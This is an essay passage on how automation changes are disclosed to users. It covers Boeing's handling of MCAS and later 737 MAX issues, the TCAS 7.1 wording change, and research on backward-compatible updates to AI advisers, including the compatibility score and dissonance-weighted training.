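The fault came from a fix for another problem. Boeing first specified that the message should depend on an optional angle-of-attack display, but dropped that requirement in November 2014, and its software supplier, Rockwell Collins, separated the two. In May 2015, Boeing noticed that the message could appear alongside a flag indicating that there was no valid sensor data, which made no sense. Collins fixed this by making the software check that the optional display was present before showing the message. Boeing's tests confirmed that the change solved this problem, and Boeing accepted it that July without realising that the message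 would no longer work on aircraft without the display.

Boeing discovered this in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. Employees reviewed the problem, decided that it did not affect safety, and put off the repair until 2020. An authorized representative agreed. In October 2017, one employee argued that Boeing should send pilots a bulletin telling them "what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a less urgent type of notice, because pilots had no specific procedure to follow when the message did not work. Boeing prepared that notice but never sent it. At a congressional hearing in 2019, Hamilton said he was not sure why.

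In August 2018, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that still described and pictured a working message. By the first crash, about 200 of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft Boeing had delivered lacked a working one. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the message was not critical to safety, but the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, pointed out that it was part of the approved design, so every MAX had to have a working one.

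The message would not have stopped MCAS, but the decision not to send the notice is still hard to defend. The notice was already written, and without it, a pilot who trusted the manual would assume the sensors agreed if the message did not appear.

### The messages after Lion Air 610

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash. It warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabilizer trim nose-down during manual flight, and that the movement might restart after pilots had reversed it with the electric trim switches. Boeing instructed pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which meant using the cutout switches. It listed the AOA DISAGREE message among the symptoms, but only for aircraft with the optional display.

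The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive with a similar warning the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing first named and explained the system to all MAX operators on 10 November, in a Multi Operator Message, after airlines asked for more information.

The bulletin gave pilots the symptoms and the remedy, the information they need most urgently in an emergency. But a pilot who did not know about MCAS could not work out why the stabilizer was moving, or that the problem could begin when the flaps finished retracting.

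On 30 January 2019, Boeing told the FAA that its rationale for leaving MCAS out of the manual "remains valid". It argued that this difference between the NG and the MAX did not affect pilots' knowledge, skills or abilities, or the safety of the flight. Under the FAA's system, a difference that meets that description requires no training. The Ethiopian crash happened less than six weeks later. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, had meanwhile described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one off" and attributed it to poor performance by the pilots.

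### Boeing's defence and its critics

Boeing has made two main arguments in its defense. The first is that it did not hide MCAS. In September 2020, it told the committee that over many years its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had expressly called it new. It also pointed out that it had told regulators about the expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during flight tests.

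The second reason is that pilots did not need a description of MCAS. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, told Congress that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft "rather than try to educate them on the system details". If MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would see a runaway stabilizer, and they already had a procedure for that.

Two outside reviews weaken the first argument without refuting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But disconnected groups within the agency had received only fragments of information about it, and the certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers its inputs or the limits of its power. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that Boeing's early briefings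 gave limited information and presented MCAS as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only under certain conditions, so FAA engineers did not examine it in detail.

These findings are compatible with Boeing's claim that it disclosed MCAS by name. FAA staff at a flight test could see the new version operating while the official responsible for the manual was still thinking of the old one. Boeing was in the best position to connect this information, but the FAA shares the blame. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, and it later delegated approval of safety analyses that covered MCAS.

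The Joint Authorities panel also thought Boeing should have highlighted MCAS as a new feature. Boeing had used an earlier version on a military tanker, but that version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the control column. The panel believed that if FAA engineers had understood these differences, they would probably have written an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unusual certification question. They wrote 88 issue papers for the MAX, but none about MCAS.

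Pilots' unions objected mainly to the second argument. Dan Carey, then president of the Allied Pilots Association, the American Airlines pilots' union, called the failure to tell pilots about MCAS a "huge error of omission". The Southwest Airlines Pilots Association sued Boeing. The 2014 presentation shows that Southwest's management had learned of the system, but the pilots' complaint was that nobody had told them.

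Muilenburg's concern about the length of manuals was reasonable. Pilots cannot remember every detail of the software, and at Gottröra in 1991 a description in two manuals did not help a crew whose airline had overlooked it. But this justifies leaving out a system only if the system cannot cause a problem that pilots need to understand quickly, and Boeing had a simulator result suggesting that MCAS could. Employees at the 2013 meeting had also given cost rather than clarity as their reason for playing down MCAS. In October 2019 Hamilton conceded that pilots wanted more information and said Boeing would add it to the manuals.

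### Would telling pilots have been enough?

The two Lion Air flights provide some evidence on each side. The first crew had never heard of MCAS but stopped it with the cutout switches, much as Boeing had assumed pilots would. They needed a third pilot's help to do so. If the next day's crew had known about MCAS, they might have recognised that extending the flaps had disabled it and kept the flaps extended. Disclosure would have improved their chances, though nobody can say by how much.

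The Ethiopian accident is a harder test because it happened four months after Boeing told airlines about MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines said that its MAX pilots had completed the differences training recommended by Boeing and approved by the FAA, and that it had briefed them on the November directive. However, the airline had relied on Logipad to brief them, so it could not be sure the crew had understood the information. MAX simulators at the time did not reproduce MCAS faults, so the crew could not have practised the failure realistically.

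The Ethiopian crew seem to have learned something from the notices, because they used the cutout switches within 40 seconds, whereas the pilots of Lion Air 610 never used them. But the Ethiopian pilots cut the power before they had trimmed the nose back up. Boeing had added a note to the bulletin that pilots "can" use electric trim to relieve the forces on the control column before using the switches. Trimming first was close to essential on this flight, but a reader could easily take the note as optional advice and remember only the switches.

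Written notice therefore probably helped the crew to recognise the problem, but it did not prepare them to recover from it. They had to decide how far to trim while the stall warning shook the column and the aircraft kept accelerating. Pilots learn to do that by practising. Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots should first meet such situations in a simulator, not with passengers on board. The FAA's own test for when reading alone is enough training supports him, because a pilot who forgot this material would be in danger.

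Training might not have been enough either. It would have had to reach thousands of pilots worldwide, and some would still have responded slowly. The most useful disclosure might have been an earlier and fuller one to the FAA's engineers. The Joint Authorities panel believed that an issue paper would probably have identified the danger of the stabilizer overpowering the elevators. Boeing could then have corrected the design before any airline flew it. An informed FAA could also have refused certification, rather than only passing a warning along to pilots.

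### The criminal cases

In January 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. On the same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct in the charge.

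Forkner was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors charged him in October 2021 with deceiving the FAA and thereby defrauding Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion of MCAS. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of the four remaining charges, all for wire fraud. The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. It does not contradict the evidence that the FAA official who approved the deletion lacked important information.

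According to the Department of Justice's case history, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court held in October 2022 that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed relatives of people who died in the crashes. This made them crime victims with a right to consult prosecutors. Judge Reed O'Connor reasoned that a properly informed FAA would have required more training, and that pilots with that training could have responded to MCAS. The Ethiopian accident supports his emphasis on training over written notice, although it cannot show that training would have worked.

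In May 2024, the Department of Justice determined that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by not setting up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and O'Connor dismissed the case at the government's request on 6 November. Michigan Public (2025) reported that under the new agreement Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant and avoid an independent monitor.

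Thirty-one families asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to revive the case, and their lawyer, Paul Cassell, argued it before three judges in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The judges refused on 31 March (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). They held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. They also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement, and that they had no power under the victims' rights law to review the dismissal itself.

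In its background summary, the Fifth Circuit attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. This explanation is too simple, because the Ethiopian crew had access to information about MCAS and the design relied on a single sensor. But the judges were deciding what rights the families had, not investigating the accidents.

The same court had told the families in 2023 that an earlier challenge was premature. Cassell complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court was now rejecting their challenge as too late. Families then asked the full Fifth Circuit to review the decision (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 15 April 2026). They argued that the ruling gave corporate defendants a loophole, because a company could put an agreement with prosecutors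 beyond challenge by breaking it.

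## Changes that aviation introduced with notice and training

Pilots also heard about some automation changes in advance. In 2012, European regulators began replacing a confusing command in airliners' collision-avoidance equipment. In 2020, the FAA required a redesigned MCAS and simulator training before airlines could carry passengers on the 737 MAX again. Boeing later revised its manuals to warn MAX pilots about an engine device that can fill the cockpit with smoke, but some pilots apparently missed the warning.

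### A clearer command from TCAS

TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If two aircraft get dangerously close, it gives the pilots a spoken instruction, called a resolution advisory, to climb, descend or change their vertical speed.

Version 7.0 of the software, which Europe had required since 2000, included the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It meant that pilots should reduce their rate of climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. Pilots had to read the required rate from their instruments, because the wording didn't even indicate whether to increase or reduce vertical speed.

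Some pilots did the opposite of what the advisory required and increased their vertical speed, which could make the conflict worse. A bulletin from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, put the number of these wrong responses at up to 23 a year. The figure leaves out how often pilots responded correctly, so it is not an error rate, but it shows that the mistake happened repeatedly.

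These pilots had misunderstood a system that nobody had changed. AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) reports that European specialists had found earlier measures alone were not working. The developers of version 7.1 therefore changed the command to "Level off, level off" rather than relying only on more training.

The new command is simpler because it always requires the same action. The ACAS II Bulletin's *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014) instructs pilots to promptly stop climbing or descending, then stay level until TCAS announces "Clear of conflict" or gives another advisory. The change removes some flexibility, since a pilot who could previously have kept climbing at 1,000 feet per minute now has to level off.

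Version 7.1 also corrected a fault in how TCAS reverses its advisories. If one crew ignores an instruction to climb and descends instead, the software may need to tell the other crew to climb. Version 7.0 did not always do this in time. Version 7.1 checks whether aircraft are following their advisories and allows reversals even when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically. FlightGlobal reported that researchers working for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had identified eight more events of this kind in Europe over five years. The researchers believed that only chance had prevented a collision each time.

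Independent teams tested version 7.1 in computer simulations, using real traffic data from Europe, Boston and New York. Such simulations can show whether the software keeps aircraft apart when pilots respond in an assumed way, but not whether a startled pilot will understand the new words. The support for the wording came mainly from the errors in service and the sensible idea that a command should name the manoeuvre it requires.

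European Union rules required TCAS II version 7.1 on new airliners from March 2012 and gave operators of existing aircraft until December 2015 to install it. Pilots learned about the change largely by reading. Eurocontrol's training slides, *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), explained what had changed and why. In the United States, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2012) advised operators to review the changes before flying with the new version.

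Reading the notice was probably enough, because a pilot who had forgotten it would still hear a plain instruction to level off. The changeover was more complicated for pilots who flew both versions, because they had to know both commands. This was true even though Eurocontrol described the versions as "backwards compatible", meaning that old and new equipment could work together.

### Repairing the 737 MAX

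The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) set the conditions for the MAX's return to service that November. Airlines had to replace the flight control software and install new display software.

| Weakness in the original aircraft | Required change |
|---|---|
| One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS needs data from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables the whole Speed Trim System, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew |
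| MCAS could activate again and again | MCAS can activate only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack |
| MCAS could move the stabilizer too far for pilots to hold the nose up | A limit on stabilizer movement lets pilots control the nose with the column alone, without trimming |
| A flight control computer could send a wrong trim command | The software monitors each computer and compares the two, and stops wrong commands from either one |
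| The AOA DISAGREE message did not work on most aircraft | The new display software provides it on every aircraft |

The new limit on stabilizer movement restores part of what pilots had relied on in earlier 737s. Pilots can again keep control of the nose by pulling back on the column, although this may not stop MCAS, so they no longer have to recognise MCAS within a few seconds and trim against it.

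Some of the other changes had little to do with MCAS. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX* describes a theoretical combination of faults that could make the stabilizer run away. No 737 had experienced this in 200 million flight hours, but Boeing wrote new software to address it. The FAA also required airlines to separate certain wires, test the angle-of-attack sensors and make a check flight in each aircraft.

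The FAA received about 230 comments on its proposal. Some people wanted Boeing to remove MCAS, and others wanted enough backup equipment to keep it running after a failure. The families of people who died on Ethiopian Airlines 302 asked whether the two sensors were truly redundant. The FAA answered that each sensor's data reaches the computers independently of the other's, and that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS.

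The reply about safety matters more. Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the software has to shut MCAS down when they disagree. That is a good solution only if pilots can fly safely without MCAS, and the FAA confirmed through analysis, simulation and flight tests that they can.

### Airline pilots in the evaluation

In September 2020, the FAA and its counterparts from Brazil, Canada and the European Union tested the revised checklists and Boeing's proposed training on airline pilots with varied levels of experience. The regulators concluded that every airline pilot flying the MAX needed special training on the ground and in a full flight simulator, followed by extra attention to certain subjects in recurrent training. Boeing had spent years trying to avoid simulator training for pilots moving from the NG.

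The evaluation also led to changes in the checklists. The regulators identified three possible improvements to the unreliable airspeed checklist. The FAA published its draft training report for comment on 6 October. The final version, issued on 16 November, simplified that checklist and corrected a typographical error in another. These revisions were small, but pilots will use the checklists under stress, when an awkward line can slow them down.

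Testing with ordinary airline pilots was a clear improvement on Boeing's assumption of a four-second response. The volunteers knew they were there to evaluate the MAX, and a surprised crew would respond to MCAS more slowly. That delay matters less after the redesign, because it should no longer make the crew lose control of the aircraft.

### What the 2020 Act requires

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It directs the FAA to make manufacturers of airliners submit "safety critical information", even where the agency has delegated certification work to them. Federal Register (2024) lists what this covers:

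- Systems that can affect the flight path, the airspeed or a function needed to control the aircraft without a command from the crew, including how these systems can fail
- The autopilot and autothrottle, including their failures and how they indicate their modes
- Failures or conditions that the manufacturer expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic result
- Handling problems that would break FAA rules if software did not correct them
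- Safety assessments of these automated systems, and of any other system or part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

MCAS would clearly have qualified. Manufacturers must also disclose later discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they have submitted. The FAA must set milestones for checking whether a change made during certification has made a system novel or unusual. These checks should catch changes like Boeing's 2016 redesign of MCAS.

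When a manufacturer applies to modify an approved aircraft, a note in the U.S. Code requires it to list all the new systems and intended changes it knows about in a single document at the start. The manufacturer can add others later. A single list could help prevent scattered disclosures like those about MCAS.

The Act also deals with assumptions about pilots. Except for routine tasks, the U.S. Code bars the FAA from delegating findings about a critical design feature, or the review of its safety assessment, until the agency has "reviewed and validated" the human-factors assumptions behind them. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's four-second assumption itself. How much this helps depends on what the agency accepts as validation. Checking the manufacturer's reasoning would be much weaker than measuring how airline pilots respond to an unexpected failure.

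The FAA has put the law into effect in stages. In November 2023, it issued guidance on identifying safety-critical information and adopted a policy of treating changes to key flight controls as "major", according to Fierce Electronics' *FAA toughens aircraft certification years after deadly Boeing Max crashes*. In January 2024, it proposed a rule that would add the disclosure duties to its regulations. In April 2024, the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) required companies that design and build aircraft to have a formal system for finding and managing hazards, a requirement that already applied to airlines.

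The FAA expected the proposed disclosure rule to cost manufacturers little, because they already submitted much of the required information. The main difference is that a manufacturer would have to specifically identify the safety-critical information. That could make a system like MCAS harder to overlook.

However, manufacturers disclose this information to the FAA, not to pilots, so pilots still depend on the agency to judge what they need to know. The disclosures are also limited to what the manufacturers themselves know.

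Congress later allowed the FAA to certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10 without the modern crew-alerting system that the Act would have required. Boeing had wanted to keep all versions of the MAX alike. In return, according to AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications*, Boeing has to equip every MAX within three years with a third source of angle-of-attack data and a switch for silencing persistent alarms.

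Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that pilots currently have to complete a long checklist when the angle-of-attack system fails, and that the upgrade will make this much simpler. The FAA advises airlines to assess the risks of these changes and update their procedures. It makes sense to do both before the first modified aircraft arrives, because pilots may fly old and new versions in the same week.

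### Smoke from the load reduction device

The MAX's engine, the CFM International LEAP-1B, has a load reduction device. If severe damage unbalances the front fan, the device separates it from the rest of the engine to protect the surrounding structure from vibration. The separation can also release more than a quart of oil into the cockpit and cabin air supply, where it becomes smoke.

Bird strikes set off the device on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023. On a flight from Havana in March, smoke filled the cabin. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reported that Boeing's safety review board decided this was not a safety concern.

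On 20 December, Southwest flight 554 was climbing through about 1,000 feet after leaving New Orleans when a bird went into the left engine. The aircraft shook violently, and the pilots began the checklist for severe engine damage. Acrid white smoke then filled the cockpit in about five seconds, according to the NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026).

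The captain could see nothing beyond the first officer beside him. He thought he might have to fly using only the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of him. When the first officer reached the step for pulling the engine fire switch, the smoke began to clear rapidly. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX* (2025) explains that the switch closed a valve, which stopped more contaminated air from entering the aircraft. The crew landed safely, and none of the 139 people on board were injured.

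In January 2024, Boeing told the FAA that the incident did not meet its criteria for a safety issue, but changed its mind three days later. It sent flight crews a bulletin in February. That year it also added an explanation of the device to the flight crew operations manual and updated the quick reference handbook, which contains the emergency checklists.

Some pilots at Southwest and American were unhappy that they learned about the device only then. A vice president of the Southwest pilots' union told the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024) that he needs to know about any system on his aircraft that has a function. The FAA confirmed that pilots' training for engine failures did not specifically cover the device.

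Boeing argued that pilots train to respond to conditions such as fire and smoke, which are "clearly evident", according to AviationPros' *After 2 Serious 737 Max Engine Incidents at Southwest, Boeing Alerts Pilots*. Boeing had defended not telling pilots about MCAS in much the same way. The argument is stronger in the engine case, because the New Orleans crew's checklist already contained the step that stopped the smoke. But a pilot who knows what the fire switch does has a reason to reach it quickly. The captain thought the same failure at night or in bad weather would have been "extremely challenging".

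Two teams at the FAA disagreed about what to do until a permanent repair was ready. One wanted all MAX operators to change their takeoff procedures. The other, which had the final say, feared that new procedures would add to pilots' workload and create new risks. *FAA will not require immediate 737 MAX engine action after bird strikes* (The Jakarta Post, November 2024) reported that the agency would follow its standard regulatory process instead.

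The NTSB was more worried, and in June 2025 its *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* made five recommendations. The most urgent was for the FAA to ensure that airlines told MAX crews about the New Orleans incident and the changes to Boeing's manuals. The NTSB also asked Boeing and CFM, in separate recommendations, to finish a software change that would limit the smoke, and asked American and European regulators to make the change mandatory. The last recommendation was for regulators to check whether related engines on Airbus and Chinese aircraft had the same problem.

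The new software will detect when the device activates and close the air valve automatically. Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* gave the first quarter of 2026 as its expected date, but Boeing and CFM were still developing it that April. At that time, the Department of Transportation's inspector general expected them to finish it during 2026 and modify the whole fleet by mid-2028. Activations are rare, and no more had been reported by January 2026, but US airlines alone were flying 612 MAX aircraft with this engine in May 2025.

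### Why the manual changes did not reach every pilot

The NTSB concluded from conversations with "several pilots" that some "may not be fully aware" of the two incidents despite the new manual pages. This was not a survey, so nobody knows how many pilots had missed the information or exactly why, but the investigations point to some likely reasons.

Boeing writes the manual, but airlines decide how to tell their pilots about a change. Southwest told its pilots what had happened at New Orleans and warned them that it could happen again. In May 2026, the NTSB was still asking two airline associations to pass this information on to their other members. A pilot elsewhere may have received the revised pages without learning about the event that prompted them, and an unexplained change to a rarely used checklist is easy to overlook.

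The early response also gave airlines little reason to treat the matter as urgent. Boeing said its bulletin gave extra emphasis to something that training should already have made clear. Southwest did not have to report the New Orleans incident to the NTSB, because the engine released oil and smoke but there was no fire or escaping debris. The NTSB began its investigation only after the FAA told it about the case in November 2024, 11 months after the incident.

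Even pilots who read the new pages had little chance to practise. DOT OIG's *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events* summarises the inspector general's audit, which found that simulators did not adequately reproduce the device or the smoke. FAA rules do not require airlines to simulate a smoke-filled cockpit. Instructors who choose to cover the subject usually just announce that there is smoke, and the pilots react as if they could not see. The captain at New Orleans was a check pilot, who assesses other pilots, but he said that talking about stress and surprise in a training room had not prepared him.

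The NTSB has looked for better ways to train pilots for smoke. It worked with Boeing, the FAA and the Southwest pilots' union in a simulator to test lenses that fit inside an oxygen mask and blur a pilot's vision. The testers better understood afterward how hard it is to complete a checklist in smoke. The NTSB now wants the FAA and the industry to develop standard, realistic exercises for all passenger airlines.

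### An update that US airlines refused

Airlines can also decline to install an update, which is the aviation equivalent of version pinning. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a version of its flight management software called U13. Ostrower (2026) reported in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that four large US airlines have kept U13 for years because its successor, U14, has too many faults.

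One of U14's faults affects vertical navigation (VNAV), which pilots in earlier surveys often reported as a source of surprises. VNAV can become unavailable after a missed approach, when pilots are already busy. The Canadian airline WestJet told Boeing about this in November 2024, but Boeing did not inform its other customers for nearly two years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*.

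The FAA reviewed the fault in October 2026 and decided that it was not a safety risk. It explained that pilots keep full control and receive "clear and unambiguous" indications (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). Pilots in simulator studies have often missed changes on their displays, so a clear indication may not be enough. Boeing gave airlines interim procedures and began work on a permanent fix.

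The airlines' caution seems reasonable, since they already know U13's weaknesses and their pilots have years of practice with it. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reported that Boeing has been going back to older software to keep delivering aircraft. But this works only on the MAX 8 and MAX 9, because the MAX 7 and MAX 10 run only on U14. United has ordered 167 MAX 10s and has said it will not accept new aircraft with that version.

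## Experiments on updating an AI adviser

Evidence about updates in aviation comes mostly from accidents, surveys and incident reports, where the software, the training and the flying conditions can all differ at once. Researchers who study AI advisers can change the software alone. They let people learn when to rely on an adviser, replace it with another version, and measure the results of their decisions.

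In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea that an AI update can be incompatible with its users. They borrowed it from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older software still works with it. Their example is a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but that makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about these mistakes, so her decisions may get worse even though the system is more accurate overall.

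### A better adviser and lower earnings

The researchers tested this with an online game, which they also describe in a workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to inspect boxes on an imaginary assembly line. An AI adviser named Marvin labelled each box as defective or not. The worker could accept the label or choose "compute", which always produced the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

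The true labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong because its mistakes followed a pattern in the boxes' visible features. For example, it might get every blue square wrong. The game showed workers the result after each box. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A worker who knew the pattern perfectly could average 3.2 cents a box.

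After 75 of the 150 boxes, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group of workers, its mistakes still followed the old pattern. Another group got a compatible update, which had a narrower pattern of mistakes, such as small blue squares, and no new errors. The remaining group got an incompatible update, which made mistakes on boxes that the old version had labelled correctly.

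The compatible update improved workers' results. With the incompatible update, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern. Their performance settled again once they had learned it.

The pay-offs made this result more likely. Raising the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85% adds about four correct labels in 75 boxes, worth at most 15 cents to someone who already knows the pattern, while accepting a single wrong label costs 16 cents. The researchers chose a large penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions, so the experiment shows that a better adviser can make people do worse, but not how often this happens when the penalty is small.

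### A score for compatibility

Bansal and colleagues then defined compatibility mathematically. Call the old version h₁ and the new one h₂, so that h₁(x) and h₂(x) are their recommendations for case x. Let A(x, u) equal 1 if action u is right for that case and 0 if it is wrong. Let m(x) be true if the user trusts the adviser on that case. An update is "locally compatible" with this user if the following holds for every x:

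If m(x) is true and A(x, h₁(x)) = 1, then A(x, h₂(x)) = 1.

In other words, the new version has to be right wherever the user trusted the old one and it was right. A developer with many users cannot track what each of them trusts. The researchers therefore also defined a "globally compatible" update, which drops m(x) from the condition and allows no new errors at all. Few updates will manage that, so they also proposed a score for how close an update comes:

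C(h₁, h₂) = Σ [A(x, h₁(x)) × A(x, h₂(x))] ÷ Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Σ means a sum over all the test cases. The product in the top of the fraction is 1 only if both versions are right, so C is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means no new errors, and 0 means the new version gets all of those cases wrong.

### When an update helps and when it hurts

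An invented adviser handles 100 cases, with the same pay-offs as in the box game. The old version is right on 80. It is right on all 75 cases of a kind where its user has learned to accept its advice without checking. It is right on only five of the other 25, so she works out all 25 herself. She earns 75 × 4 = 300 cents.

The new version is right on 90 cases. The table shows three forms it could take and what the user earns with each if she keeps her old habits.

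| Version | Right on the 75 cases she trusts | Right on the 25 she works out herself | Accuracy | Compatibility | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 75 | 5 | 80% | n/a | 300 cents |
| New, no negative flips | 75 | 15 | 90% | 80/80 = 1 | 300 cents |
| New, five negative flips where she does the work | 75 | 15 | 90% | 75/80 ≈ 0.94 | 300 cents |
| New, five negative flips where she trusts it | 70 | 20 | 90% | 75/80 ≈ 0.94 | 200 cents |

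In the last row, she earns 70 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 200 cents, a third less than before, even though the new version makes half as many mistakes. The same number of negative flips costs her nothing if they occur in cases she works out herself. A developer could not tell these two updates apart by their accuracy or compatibility scores.

The fully compatible update does no harm, but it does not help her at first either, because it improves only in cases where she ignores its advice. To benefit, she has to notice these improvements. If she learned exactly when to trust the new version, she would earn 90 × 4 = 360 cents with any of the three forms.

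Each negative flip she accepts costs her 20 cents, the 4 she used to earn plus the 16-cent penalty. Each correct answer she starts accepting earns her 4. The update therefore helps only if she starts accepting more than five correct answers for every negative flip she accepts. In the last row, only 20 such answers are available, so she could reach at most 280 cents until she also learned to avoid the five new errors.

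### Training a model to keep its old successes

A developer can also try to prevent new errors during training. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For a yes-or-no question, Bansal and colleagues used a standard measure called log loss:

L(x, y, h₂) = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and p is the probability the new model gives to "yes". The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. But it does not depend on the old model, so a new error costs no more than an old one. The researchers added a term they called dissonance:

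D(x, y, h₁, h₂) = 1(h₁(x) = y) × L(x, y, h₂)

The first factor equals 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. Dissonance therefore repeats the loss for the old model's successes and is zero for its mistakes. The new training objective combines the two:

L_c = L + λ_c × D

The developer chooses λ_c, the weight on dissonance. With λ_c = 2, a bad prediction counts three times as much if the old model got that case right. With λ_c = 0, compatibility has no effect on training.

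The researchers tried this on three datasets, with models predicting whether a convicted person would reoffend, whether a patient would die in hospital, and whether a borrower would fail to repay. They first trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, both in the ordinary way. The table gives averages over 500 runs for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and for a small neural network. Ranking quality is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5.

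| Prediction | Method | Ranking quality, old to new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Failure to repay | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

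Every update improved the ranking, but no new model was right on more than 76% of the cases the old model got right. The worst one got 60% of those cases wrong, so its overall accuracy cannot have been very high. If the old model was right half the time, the new one could be right at most 70% of the time, and less if the old one was better. Some of the incompatibility may therefore come from the cutoff each model uses to decide between yes and no, which ranking quality does not measure. An old model trained on only 200 examples is also a poor stand-in for a product that people already rely on.

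Adding dissonance made the new models more compatible. Raising λ_c reduced accuracy only slightly at first, but reaching high compatibility could reduce it much more. The researchers also tested two versions of dissonance that trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. Both did worse on all three datasets because the new model also learned the old one's poorly calibrated confidence, and one version copied its mistakes too. Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) suggests that when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, developers should explain to users how the model has changed.

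Other software can also depend on what a model already gets right. Backward Compatibility ML's *Project Overview*, which documents an open-source library based on this work, describes a fraud check that looks for fake company names such as "G00gle" in scanned receipts. If an update makes the text-recognition model confuse zeros with the letter o, the fraud check fails even if the model is more accurate overall. The library adds a second measure, the share of the new model's mistakes that the old one also made. In the 100-case example, that share is 100% without negative flips and 50% with five of them.

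### Negative flips in language models

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, introduced a measure of the errors an update causes. It defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) instead divide the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right, so their rate equals 1 − C. Five negative flips in the 100-case example are 5% by the first definition and 6.25% by the second, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

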